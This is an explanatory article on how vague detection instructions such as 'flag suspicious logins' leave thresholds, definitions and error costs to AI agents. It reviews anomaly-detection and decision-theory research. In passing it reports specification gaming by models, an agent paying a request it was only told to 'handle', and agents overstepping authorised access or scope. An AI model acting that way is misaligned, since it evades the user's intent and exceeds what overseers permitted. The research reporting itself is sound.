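# Vague detection goals for AI agents: how "flag anything suspicious" becomes a threshold, and what goes wrong

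## What a vague detection instruction leaves open

In a detection task, an observer watches a stream of cases and raises an alert when a certain kind of event occurs. Radar operators, spam filters and doctors who read scans all do this, and now AI agents do too. An agent is a program built around a large language model that reads data, calls software tools and works in steps towards a goal set in ordinary language. People tend to set these goals loosely. "Flag anything suspicious" leaves out what counts as suspicious, how much evidence should trigger an alert and which mistakes would do the most harm. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that several different behaviours would satisfy it but the person who gave it would accept only some of them.

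Suppose the office manager of a small company connects an agent to the firm's login records and tells it to "flag suspicious logins". Each record lists the account name, time, device, rough location and whether the password was correct. This morning's records include a 2 a.m. login to the bookkeeper's account from a hotel abroad, and a login to the warehouse account after several wrong passwords. Two salespeople are also sharing one account, logged in from different cities at the same time.

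Before the agent can sort these entries, it has to decide four things the instruction doesn't specify. One is which events count as suspicious. If "suspicious" means an outsider with a stolen password, the shared sales account is harmless. If it means a breach of company rules, the shared account is the clearest case of the morning and the hotel login may not matter.

Even if the manager cares only about outsiders, the agent doesn't know how much evidence it needs before raising an alert. The hotel login is consistent with both a thief and a business trip, and the instruction doesn't specify whether a break-in must be possible, likely, or almost certain. A sensible threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed break-in, which the manager hasn't said either. An alert might take two minutes of her time, or it might lock the bookkeeper out on payday. She also hasn't said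 what the agent should do when it is unsure. It could alert anyway, keep quiet, wait for the next login, hand the case to her, or ask her what she meant.

### The basic terms

A false positive, or false alarm, is an alert about an event that did not happen or did not matter. For example, the agent flags the bookkeeper's login from a hotel, and the manager calls and learns that the bookkeeper is staying there. A false negative, or miss, is a real event that the agent did not flag, such as a stranger guessing the warehouse password, looking around for a week and leaving. Which alerts count as false depends on how the event is defined. An alert about the shared sales account is a false alarm if the manager is worried about thieves, but correct if the manager is worried about rule-breaking.

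The base rate is the share of all logins made by an intruder. At a small company it is very low, since staff log in all day and break-ins are rare. An agent that wrongly flags only a small fraction of legitimate logins may still produce more false alarms than correct alerts, because there are so many legitimate logins. A low base rate also makes accuracy a poor measure of the agent, because one that never raised an alert would be right about nearly every login.

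The agent's belief about a login is the probability it assigns to an intrusion, given the evidence. Many detectors instead produce a score, which is any number that ranks logins from least to most suspicious. A detector might add one point for a new device and two for a foreign address. A belief can serve as a score, but a score of seven need not mean a 70 per cent chance of an intrusion. The threshold is the belief or score at or above which the agent raises an alert.

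An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose it gives each login in a large batch a 70 per cent probability of being an intrusion. If about seven in ten are intrusions, the agent is calibrated at that level. If only one in ten is, the agent is overconfident, and a threshold on its stated probabilities will let through far more false alarms than the manager expects.

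Recall is the share of real intrusions that the agent flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are about real intrusions. A manager notices low precision within days because she follows up on the alerts herself. Low recall is much harder to notice, since nobody tells her about the intrusions the agent missed. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but usually lowers precision.

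A ROC curve shows how the errors trade off across all possible thresholds. To draw one, the manager would need a set of old logins that she has since investigated. She would move the threshold from strictest to loosest and plot, at each setting, the share of intrusions flagged (recall) against the share of honest logins flagged (the false-alarm rate). The area under the curve, or AUROC, measures how well the scores rank the logins. An AUROC of 1 means every intrusion ranks above every honest login, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The curve describes how well the detector can distinguish intrusions from honest logins, and the threshold determines which point on the curve it operates at. Two agents with identical curves can therefore send very different numbers of alerts if their thresholds differ.

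### The threshold that nobody set

By leaving out a threshold, the manager leaves the agent to set one, though she may feel she has kept the matter open. Any agent that alerts on some logins and not on others behaves as if it had a threshold, even if it never computed a probability. If we ranked the logins by how likely an intrusion seemed to the agent, the alerts would begin at some point in the ranking. That point is the implied threshold, meaning the threshold that best explains the agent's actual decisions, regardless of how the agent describes them.

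The point at which an agent starts flagging is rarely exact. A language model may flag one login and an hour later pass over a slightly stranger one, so its implied threshold is only the line that best fits its decisions, with some falling on the wrong side. Agents that flag everything or nothing also have thresholds, at the two ends of the scale.

An agent's implied threshold also implies how it weighs misses against false alarms. If it alerts on slight doubt, it acts as though a miss were much worse than a false alarm, while waiting for near-certainty implies the opposite. Researchers can infer this weighting from an agent's decisions, as *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does for emergency triage by models whose prompts set no priority between the errors. The agent's own description is a less reliable guide, because "erring on the side of caution" could mean sending more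 alerts or hesitating to send any.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about the goal

An agent can know whether an intruder was behind a login without knowing whether the manager wants to hear about logins of that kind, or the reverse. With the shared sales account, it may be practically certain what happened, because the same two employees use the same password every day, and still not know whether to report it. To decide, it needs to know the manager's preference, which no further log entry would show. With the hotel login, the manager plainly wants to hear about thieves, but the agent cannot tell whether this is one. A travel booking would help with that.

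Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue for treating doubt about the task separately. Earlier machine-learning systems did one fixed job, but a user may want any of a great many jobs from a language model. The uncertainty in its answer therefore combines uncertainty about which task the user has in mind with uncertainty about the answer under each possible task. They argue that better training on facts cannot remove doubt about the task, because it arises when the user leaves out information, and even an agent that could answer every fully stated question correctly would still face it. They also argue that the textbook division of uncertainty into reducible and irreducible kinds breaks down for language-model agents, because doubt that looks irreducible from the records alone may vanish after one question to the user.

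A single confidence score doesn't show why an agent is unsure. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent with low confidence. The cause may be that many similar products match the request, in which case the agent should proceed carefully, or that the user asked for a shirt without giving a colour or size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore has the agent report one number for its confidence that the chosen action moves the task forward, given its current understanding, and another for how far it estimates the user's goal is from being fully stated.

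The same split applies to logins. "Fifty per cent suspicious" could mean an even chance that a thief used the account, or that an employee certainly broke a rule and there is an even chance that the manager cares. The agent can let her decide about the hotel login, which is called deferral, but that settles only one login. If it instead asks her whether rule-breaking counts, which is a clarification question, her answer also covers every later shared account. Calibration depends on that answer too, because nobody can count how often a 70 per cent belief came true before deciding what event the belief was about.

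How much a vague goal leaves open depends on what else the agent knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and context together don't determine which actions the user intends. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. By this definition, "flag suspicious logins" might be specific enough for an agent that also has a written security policy and a year of the manager's reactions to past alerts, but it leaves nearly everything open for an agent on its first day without either.

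### Incomplete goals and wrong goals

An incomplete goal, such as "flag suspicious logins", permits the behaviour the user wants but also a lot that she doesn't want. A wrong goal is worse, because unwanted behaviour meets it better than wanted behaviour does. For example, if a manager judged the agent by the number of alerts it sent, an agent that flagged the entire staff every morning would outscore one that flagged only thieves.

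She and colleagues illustrate the incomplete kind with a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask for confirmation. It pays, although nothing in "handle" favours paying over rejecting. It should have shown the user the pending requests and asked what to do.

Researchers usually discuss wrong goals under the name specification gaming. *Specification gaming the flip side of AI ingenuity*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, defines this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for getting the bottom face of the red block high off the floor. The robot earned the reward without stacking the blocks by flipping the red one over, which put its bottom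 face on top.

Language models do the same with objectives in plain text. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, the model had a sales quota it could not reach with valid sales, and the researchers checked whether it logged invalid ones. In another, one of several task files was empty, and the model could pass by inventing an answer because the automatic check looked only for the right format. Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, including Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the rates are dated.

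An incomplete instruction needs the missing sentence, but adding a sentence to a wrong instruction may not be enough to fix it. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to exploit particular features of the environment, gaming fell substantially but did not stop.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction within reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, between flawed rewards and environments whose designers left some constraint implicit. It acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task. For example, an agent can perfectly obey "Catch every intruder" by flagging every login. One could call the goal wrong, because it favours many alerts over good judgement, or incomplete, because the manager forgot to mention that false alarms cause her problems too.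 Either way, she hasn't specified how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed intruder.

### Completing a goal with no attacker involved

Agents routinely fill gaps in their instructions, and this can do damage. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *When Convenience Becomes Risk* about agents that act directly on a computer by running commands, editing files and changing settings. Users state the result they want but leave out limits, such as whether changes may be permanent, which files are in scope, and how far a service may be open to the internet. The agent has to supply these details before it can act, a step the paper calls semantic completion. Several plans will then achieve the stated result, and some will cross a boundary that the user took for granted. This can happen without an attack, unlike prompt injection, in which an outsider hides hostile instructions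 in material the agent reads.

A login monitor with wide access could go wrong in this way. It might search the bookkeeper's email to find out whether she is travelling, or lock the warehouse account as a precaution in the middle of a delivery. Both steps serve the goal of dealing with suspicious logins, but the manager didn't authorise either of them.

Lu and colleagues' evidence is qualitative and comes from one agent, OpenClaw, which they ran in a container with write access to some folders on the host machine. They gave it everyday requests, largely as dry runs, and studied the plans it produced. Asked to make an app accessible to collaborators, it repeatedly planned shared hosting, a reverse proxy (a server that relays outside traffic to the app) and new user accounts. These choices are defensible, but they expose much more of the system than the request required. The paper's more alarming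 plans, such as opening firewall ports broadly or deleting data to stop a crash, are mostly illustrations of what an agent could do under the same goals.

*Just Do It!?* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also includes underspecified tasks among its patterns of failure. Agents given such tasks make their own assumptions, guess and take shortcuts in a rush to finish. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rewords harmless instructions in four ways to make agents misbehave, one of which is to leave out task details and safety limits. Because the rewording is designed to cause failures, the results can show that such failures are possible but not how common they are in normal use.

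Lu and colleagues found that specifying part of a request only partly limited the agent's plans. When a repair request named a specific project folder, the agent tended to plan changes inside that folder. When they kept the folder but changed the goal back to giving collaborators access, the plans again extended beyond it, to publishing the code and sharing the deployment. A manager who tells her agent exactly which accounts to watch should expect a similar result, because she has narrowed where it looks but left it to decide what counts as a suspicious login.

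## Defining what counts as suspicious

"Suspicious" is harder to define than "login with a wrong password" or "video that contains a weapon." An agent flagging wrong passwords has little to decide, because each login record lists whether the password was correct. Weapons are nearly as clear. People may disagree about whether a kitchen knife or a toy gun counts, but they can all see the object. Whether something is suspicious depends on where and when it happens and on what people there consider normal. It also depends on the observer inferring something a camera can't record, such as the intentions of a man standing on a doorstep.

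Much of the research on this problem comes from video anomaly detection, in which software looks for abnormal moments in video. *Language-Guided Open-World Video Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of behaviour that is normal in one setting and abnormal in another. Older crime datasets treat a pedestrian on a road as normal, but an operator watching a freeway would want an alert. Running is usually normal, but not in a library. Hospital managers may want to hear about people without masks only during a flu outbreak.

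Liu and colleagues therefore treat the definition as a second input. They write the label as y = F(v, z), where v is the video, z is the current definition and y is "normal" or "abnormal". A detector that receives only v applies the single definition it learned from its training data. Liu and colleagues use the term "concept drift" for what happens when the user's definition changes and some of the detector's labels become wrong, even if the videos look the same.

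The formula assumes that the video and the definition are enough to decide every case. With a word like "suspicious" they may not be, because the observer still has to infer what is going on. In *QVAD*, Bekit, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed, vague prompts such as "Is there an anomaly?" are a main cause of missed events. In their system, one model describes a clip and a language model then generates questions for it about details, for instance to distinguish someone running for exercise from someone fleeing. In one example, the first description is of a person sitting on the floor with two others standing over them, and the system labels the clip normal. When a follow-up question about whether anyone is restraining or threatening the person gets the answer yes, the system changes the label to anomalous because restraint fits assault.

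That clip comes from a benchmark's "arrest" category, so the new label counted as correct. If the people standing were police officers, though, "assault" was the wrong inference. The procedure also leans towards suspicion, because it stops early only if the estimated probability of an anomaly rises above 0.7. A reassuring answer leads to another question until the turns run out. Some definitions explicitly include the observer's inference. The legal standard for banks' suspicious activity reports, for example, depends partly on what the bank had reason to suspect.

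### Four ways to define it

The office manager could define suspicious logins as departures from the normal pattern, which saves her from having to predict what an intruder will do. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2025) defines anomalies this way, as deviations from the usual behaviour in a particular environment. But most unusual events are harmless, and an agent with this definition will report a new employee's first week, a replacement laptop and the bookkeeper's first trip abroad. It will also miss harmful events that happen regularly. If an intruder was already logging in every night while the agent learned the normal pattern, the agent will treat those logins as normal.

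A list of named events is easier to check. The manager might list logins to former employees' accounts and correct passwords entered after several wrong ones. The agent will then miss any kind of break-in she did not think of, and it will report harmless events that match a name on the list. UCF-Crime, a widely used set of 1,900 surveillance videos, includes arrest among its 13 categories of abnormal event, so a detector that follows the list will report police officers doing their jobs. Names can also overlap. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) uses written descriptions of each UCF-Crime category, and both "shoplifting" and "stealing" have a description of someone leaving a shop quickly with goods and bypassing the checkout.

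Written rules with exceptions can take account of place and time. "Report any login from abroad unless the employee has a trip on the calendar" would avoid reporting most business travel. It would still miss an intruder who logs in from the employee's own country, and it would report an employee who forgot to enter a trip. Intruders can also exploit each exception, since anyone who can read the calendar knows when a foreign login will go unreported. Bekit and colleagues object that fixed rules cannot adjust to what a particular scene contains, so they generate new questions for each clip.

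The manager may find it easier to recognise a suspicious login than to describe one, so she could label a few dozen old logins and let the agent work from those. But the labels do not identify which feature of a login mattered. If all her examples of break-ins happened at night, the agent may report night shifts and miss a break-in at noon. Borodin and colleagues describe the same weakness in detectors trained on whole videos labelled normal or abnormal. These detectors tend to pick up the most striking patterns and background features, so they raise false alarms and miss subtle events.

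A detector trained on labelled examples may also perform poorly in new settings. Liu and colleagues trained an existing detector, PEL, on XD-Violence, a collection of violent scenes from films and the web. Its AUROC was 43.0 per cent on a set of traffic videos and 30.8 per cent on a more varied set. Both scores are below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the detector ranked normal moments above abnormal ones more often than not. When trained on UCF-Crime instead, it scored 86.3 and 70.0 per cent on the same sets.

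### The doorbell camera study

If the user doesn't define "suspicious", a language model applies its own definition. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) examined this in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They selected 928 Amazon Ring doorbell videos that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had posted to Ring's neighbourhood app in 2019, each showing one person. Paid annotators sorted the videos into six activities. Three counted as crimes and made up 39.4 per cent of the sample: theft, breaking into a vehicle and breaking into a home, including attempts. In the other three, the person waited at the door, left the door straight away or talked to a resident.

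Two annotators watched each video and answered questions about it. In 40 per cent of cases they disagreed on at least one question, and a third annotator broke the tie. Besides the activity, the questions also covered the time of day and the person's gender and skin tone, so the figure overstates disagreement about the activity itself.

The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video. They used two prompts, "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?", and ran each three times per video, which produced 2,784 responses per model and prompt. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question in about 81 per cent of runs, and its percentages below exclude refusals.

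| Model | Answered yes to crime | Answered yes to police | Answered yes to police when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43.0% |

When the models recommended calling the police, they had almost always answered "no" or given an ambiguous answer when asked whether the same video showed a crime. In one video, which annotators described as someone waiting for an answer at a door, GPT-4 described a person standing near a door and reading some papers, and found no sign of a crime. When asked about calling the police, it said the same person was lingering suspiciously and might be stealing mail, and recommended a call as a precaution.

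Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency. The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a resident might sensibly call the police about someone who has not yet committed a crime. The prompt also raised some suspicion by describing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". The researchers thought residents were unlikely to call as often as Gemini and Claude recommended, but they did not test people on the same videos.

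Claude recommended calling the police almost as often without a crime as with one. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, the rates were 45.1 per cent without a crime and 45.4 per cent with one. Gemini treated someone who came to the door and left at once much like a burglar. All three models were more likely to recommend calling the police at night. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend it in neighbourhoods with more white residents, after the researchers controlled for the activity and other factors. The prompts did not mention the neighbourhood. With all these factors included, the regressions explained only 10 to 37 per cent of the variation in answers, depending on the model.

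Random variation explains little of the disagreement between models. Across repeated runs on the same video, each model gave a different type of answer less than 10 per cent of the time. Pairs of models disagreed far more often, from 30.4 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and Gemini to 76.8 per cent for GPT-4 and Claude. Each model was therefore fairly consistent about when to call the police, but its standard was unwritten and differed from those of the other models.

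Newer models replaced all three long ago, so the rates are out of date. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, still cite the study as evidence that language models apply social norms inconsistently, but their paper is a survey and does not retest the doorbell question.

### When a detector ignores the definition

Writing a definition helps only if the detector uses it. Song and Lee call this definition following. If the user asks it to detect shootings, a detector that follows its definition gives high scores to shootings but not to explosions. A detector with what they call definition blindness gives both events high scores whichever one the user asks for, though it can still be good at detecting that something is wrong.

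Liu and colleagues built LaGoVAD, a detector that accepts a written definition of abnormal events alongside the video. To test it under changing definitions, they devised a measure called drift@5. They chose five subsets of a benchmark's abnormal events, treated only the events in one subset as abnormal each time, and averaged the results. LaGoVAD achieved an AUROC of 85.7 on XD-Violence and 85.6 on MSAD, a benchmark that includes crimes, traffic incidents and mishaps. It outscored the systems it was compared with, which they took as evidence that it copes with changing definitions.

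The problem lies in what the test compares. Suppose the user asks for shootings. The detector should score frames of a shooting above normal frames, and also above frames of an explosion, which is abnormal but not what the user asked for. Drift@5 puts the normal frames and the unwanted anomalies into one pool of negatives. Song and Lee show that for each definition the overall score is a weighted average:

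AUROC = w × AUROC against normal frames + (1 − w) × AUROC against unwanted anomalies

Here w is the share of normal frames in the pool, which is 96.4 per cent on UCF-Crime, 87.9 per cent on XD-Violence and 88.5 per cent on MSAD. The comparison between wanted and unwanted anomalies, which depends on the definition, therefore carries at most about an eighth of the weight. On MSAD, LaGoVAD scored 89.9 against normal frames and 49.4 against unwanted anomalies, for a weighted average of 85.2. If it had separated wanted from unwanted anomalies perfectly, its average would have risen only to about 91.

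Song and Lee then tested a detector that could not follow a definition. LaGoVAD processes the video before combining it with the text, and one branch of the network produces anomaly scores from that first stage. This branch never receives the definition, so its scores are the same whatever the user asks for. On drift@5, its AUROC came within 1.2 points of the full model's on XD-Violence and 0.6 on MSAD. At separating wanted from unwanted anomalies, the full model had an AUROC of 49.9 on UCF-Crime, 55.4 on XD-Violence and 49.4 on MSAD, close to the 50 expected from random guessing.

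When Liu and colleagues rebuilt LaGoVAD so that the text no longer influenced detection, its average score across seven datasets fell from 76.4 to 73.8. This suggests training with definitions made the model a somewhat better general detector, but the comparison did not test whether it reported different events when the definition changed.

Song and Lee propose three tests that directly measure how well a detector follows the definition it is given. The first leaves out normal frames and measures how well the detector ranks the wanted event above other anomalies. The second keeps the normal frames and measures how much better the detector finds an event under the right definition than under a wrong one. The third uses clips containing two different abnormal events and measures how much the right definition helps the detector pick the right event. A detector that ignores its definition scores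 zero on the second and third tests, however good it is at spotting anomalies. A detector whose scores change with the wording gets credit only if they move towards the event the definition describes.

The researchers also ran the tests on general vision-language models, which can answer questions about images and text. For each frame, the model received the definition and had to score from 0 to 1 whether that event was happening. In the table of results on XD-Violence, the first column is an AUROC, and the others show the gain in AUROC points from using the right definition in clips with more than one event. They spliced events together to make one set of clips and took the other from 43 videos in which several events really occurred.

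| System | Wanted event against other anomalies | Gain in spliced clips | Gain in natural videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 41.0 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| VadCLIP | 60.8 | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 55.4 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 71.1 | 36.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4 | 34.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.5 | 27.1 | −6.1 |
| DeCoS | 87.1 | 53.5 | 36.1 |

The general models clearly responded to the definition in the spliced clips, but the benefit disappeared in natural videos. One possible reason is that a spliced clip joins two unrelated scenes, while in a natural video a riot and a shooting may involve the same street and the same people. The natural set has only 89 queries, so the exact values are uncertain. The models are also small by current standards, and judging one frame at a time makes events hard to recognise.

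### The proposed repair

DeCoS, in the bottom row of the table, is Song and Lee's own method. For each definition, it scores how much closer a frame is to that definition than to a description of normal video, then subtracts the average score across all the definitions. Suppose an explosion frame scores 0.10 for "explosion", 0.08 for "shooting" and 0.03 for "riot". The average is 0.07, so the adjusted scores are 0.03, 0.01 and −0.04. The subtraction removes the increase that all three scores share because the frame looks generally alarming.

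A small trained network then adds a correction, also centred on zero. Finally, DeCoS multiplies the result by the anomaly score from the branch of LaGoVAD that doesn't use the definitions. That branch is good at detecting that something is wrong, and comparing the definitions determines what it is.

DeCoS beat the best rival by 7.3 to 16.0 AUROC points, depending on the benchmark, at ranking the wanted event above other anomalies. Drift@5 barely reflected the improvement. On MSAD, DeCoS and LaGoVAD both scored 85.2 on Drift@5, even though DeCoS was 12.8 points better at separating wanted from unwanted anomalies. DeCoS also worked when the researchers replaced event names with plain descriptions, scoring between 71.8 and 86.3 on the first test. On the second MSAD test, however, the right definition improved average precision, another measure of ranking, more for InternVL3 than for DeCoS.

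DeCoS works best when the user supplies several definitions. If there is only one, DeCoS compares it with "normal", and its score on the first XD-Violence test falls from 87.1 to 79.7. A manager who writes a single definition of a suspicious login has the same problem. Song and Lee caution that they tested only events from existing benchmarks, some of which were close to events in the training data, so the results may not extend to every definition a user might write. Explosions and shootings are also much easier to describe than suspicious behaviour.

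### Own knowledge or a list of events

Borodin and colleagues compared vague and specific prompts on the 290 test clips of UCF-Crime (150 normal, 140 abnormal). They tested six small vision-language models with four prompts. One was a short instruction to answer 1 for any deviant, abnormal or criminal behaviour and 0 otherwise. Another told the model to apply its own knowledge of what counts as deviant. The other two gave worked examples and listed six kinds of event: abuse, fighting, car accidents, explosions or fire, shootings, and riots. One of them also asked the model to write out its reasoning.

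The researchers then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 1,610 labelled clips by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The table gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

| Model | Short instruction | Own knowledge | Event list and examples | Event list, examples and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 71 / 96 | 64 / 98 | 85 / 79 | 82 / 59 |
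| InternVL3-2B | 84 / 34 | 100 / 11 | 100 / 1 | 62 / 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 96 / 64 | 88 / 75 | 100 / 10 | 70 / 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 96 / 77 | 96 / 57 | 100 / 33 | 91 / 38 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 62 / 61 | 22 / 23 | 3 / 3 | 13 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94 / 87 | 98 / 64 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 33 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 87 / 95 | 87 / 94 | 90 / 95 | 87 / 95 |
| InternVL3-2B, fine-tuned | 89 / 91 | 98 / 86 | 94 / 83 | 67 / 78 |
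| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 99 / 72 | 97 / 85 | 94 / 86 | 89 / 70 |

Given the same instruction to use their own knowledge, Gemma caught almost every abnormal clip but raised many false alarms, while InternVL3-2B caught about one abnormal clip in nine and raised no false alarms. All six models had lower recall when given the event list and examples than when told to use their own knowledge. Four reached perfect precision with the list and examples, but InternVL3-2B did so by flagging only one abnormal clip out of 140. Video-LLaVA's scores of 3 per cent are so far below guessing that it may have failed to return answers in the right format.

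Borodin and colleagues conclude that long prompts overwhelm small models. The list in the prompts may also have contributed to the poor results, because it matches the six categories of XD-Violence rather than the thirteen of UCF-Crime. It leaves out burglary, robbery, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism, all of which UCF-Crime counts as abnormal. A model that followed the list would ignore a shoplifter, and the benchmark would record a miss. The same prompts also required the event to be clearly visible and the model to have high confidence, which would lower recall with any list. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the examples, the list and the demand for confidence, because all three were added at once.

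Fine-tuning made most results much less dependent on the prompt, which the researchers count as an advantage. It would help a user who wants to flag exactly what UCF-Crime labels as abnormal. But after fine-tuning, Gemma found 95 per cent of abnormal clips even when the list in the prompt omitted theft, probably because it flagged thefts anyway. If so, it had learned the benchmark's definition and relied less on the one in the prompt. The benchmark cannot show this because it grades every prompt against the same labels.

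The precision figures would not apply to a working camera either, because nearly half the test clips are abnormal. With the short instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged roughly 5 per cent of normal clips. At that rate, if only one clip in a thousand were abnormal, fewer than two in a hundred of its alerts would be correct.

### Rewriting "flag suspicious logins"

The office manager can do better than any single type of definition by combining them. If her concern is outsiders getting in, she might write:

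> A login is suspicious if someone who does not work here gets into a company account. This includes a correct password straight after several wrong ones on a device the account has not used before, any login to the account of someone who has left the company, and logins to one person's account from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. It does not include the two salespeople using the shared sales account from their own computers, even at the same time, a login from abroad on an employee's usual device during a trip on the staff calendar, or wrong passwords with no successful login afterwards. Some cases are borderline. If the bookkeeper's account logs in at 2 a.m. from a hotel abroad and the calendar shows no trip, the login counts as suspicious. She may have forgotten to enter the trip, but nothing in the records explains the login. If an employee uses the warehouse account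 from her own work computer without permission, she breaks the rules, but the login does not count as suspicious because she works here.

The first sentence names the event itself, and the list gives signs of it. If an intruder does something not on the list, the agent can still assess whether an outsider has got in. Naming the event also lets the manager check an alert afterwards by finding out who logged in. The exceptions cover unusual logins she already knows are harmless, and the borderline cases show what she wants flagged when the rules alone don't make it obvious.

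She can check whether the agent follows this definition by giving it the same morning's records twice, the second time with a definition about employees breaking password rules. The shared sales account should go from ignored to the top of the list, and the hotel login should drop. If the alerts stay the same, the agent is still using its own idea of what is suspicious. Even if the agent passes this check, she still has to specify how likely a break-in must be before it interrupts her.

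## Turning the costs of errors into a threshold

The office manager can calculate the agent's threshold from the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed takeover. The examples below use the manager's definition, in which a login is a takeover if an outsider is using the account, and call all other logins ordinary.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the agent's belief that a login is a takeover, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. If the agent alerts, it makes an error only if the login is ordinary, which has probability 1 − p. Its expected cost, meaning the average cost over many logins with the same belief, is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it stays quiet, it makes an error only if the login is a takeover, so the expected cost is p × c_FN. Alerting costs no more than staying quiet when

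(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the agent should alert when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/101, or just under 0.01. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested small language models on this rule with five pairs of costs. The thresholds ran from 0.091, where a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, to 0.909, where a false alarm was ten times as bad as a miss. In one of their cases, a model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to help a student who then dropped out cost 1,000, so the model should have offered support whenever it put the probability of dropping out above 100/1,100,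 or 0.091.

Jeffrey (1956) points out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that a choice between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value, so the manager doesn't need to assign a value to everything that might happen. Here each difference is between the cost of the wrong action and the cost of the right one in the same situation. Suppose a missed takeover would cost the company 500 and a takeover caught promptly would still cost 100, because someone has to reset passwords and check what the intruder saw. Then c_FN is 400, the amount the alert saves. Doubling every cost doesn't change the threshold, so the manager can measure costs in hours of work instead of money.

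Calculating the threshold requires both costs. In half of their test items, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, for example that the support takes about 45 minutes to arrange. When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, they correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, on only 11 to 43 per cent of items. An agent that doesn't notice that "flag suspicious logins" also leaves out the costs has no reason to ask the manager for them.

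### How the base rate enters

The formula contains no base rate because p already includes it. The agent's belief about a login should combine how common takeovers are with what the details of this login suggest. Bayes' rule gives the combination, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

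If 10 logins in 10,000 are takeovers, the odds of a takeover before any evidence are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence appears in takeovers as in ordinary logins. If a foreign login on a new device is 50 times as common among takeovers, multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 999, a probability of about 4.8 per cent. An agent that ignored the base rate would take the odds to be 50 to 1 and report a probability of 98 per cent.

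In odds form, the rule is to alert when the odds of a takeover are at least c_FP / c_FN. Putting this together with Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be:

likelihood ratio ≥ (c_FP / c_FN) × odds against a takeover before the evidence

At a cost ratio of 100 and starting odds of 999 to 1 against a takeover, the agent should flag a login only if the evidence is at least about ten times as common among takeovers as among ordinary logins. If takeovers were ten times rarer, the evidence would need to be about 100 times as common. So when an agent moves to a company where takeovers are rarer, a threshold on its raw score has to rise, even though a threshold on the probability of a takeover can stay the same.

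### A month of logins

Suppose the company has 10,000 logins a month, of which 10 are takeovers, and a detector gives each login a score. Scores for ordinary logins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for takeovers follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 2. Real scores are rarely this tidy, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic. The detector ranks logins well, with an AUROC of 0.92.

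The likelihood ratio at a score x is the height of the takeover curve divided by the height of the ordinary curve, which simplifies to e^(2x − 2). At a cost ratio of R, the agent should alert when this is at least 999/R. Taking logarithms gives the score threshold:

x = 1 + ½ ln(999 / R)

For a cost ratio of 100, ln(9.99) is 2.30, so the threshold is 2.15. About 1.57 per cent of the 9,990 ordinary logins score higher than that, which makes 157 false alarms. Takeover scores average 2, so about 44 per cent of the 10 takeovers score above 2.15, and the agent catches 4.4 of them. The same steps give the other rows.

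| Cost ratio | Belief threshold | Score threshold | False alarms a month | Takeovers caught, of 10 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.45 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 63% | 99.9% |
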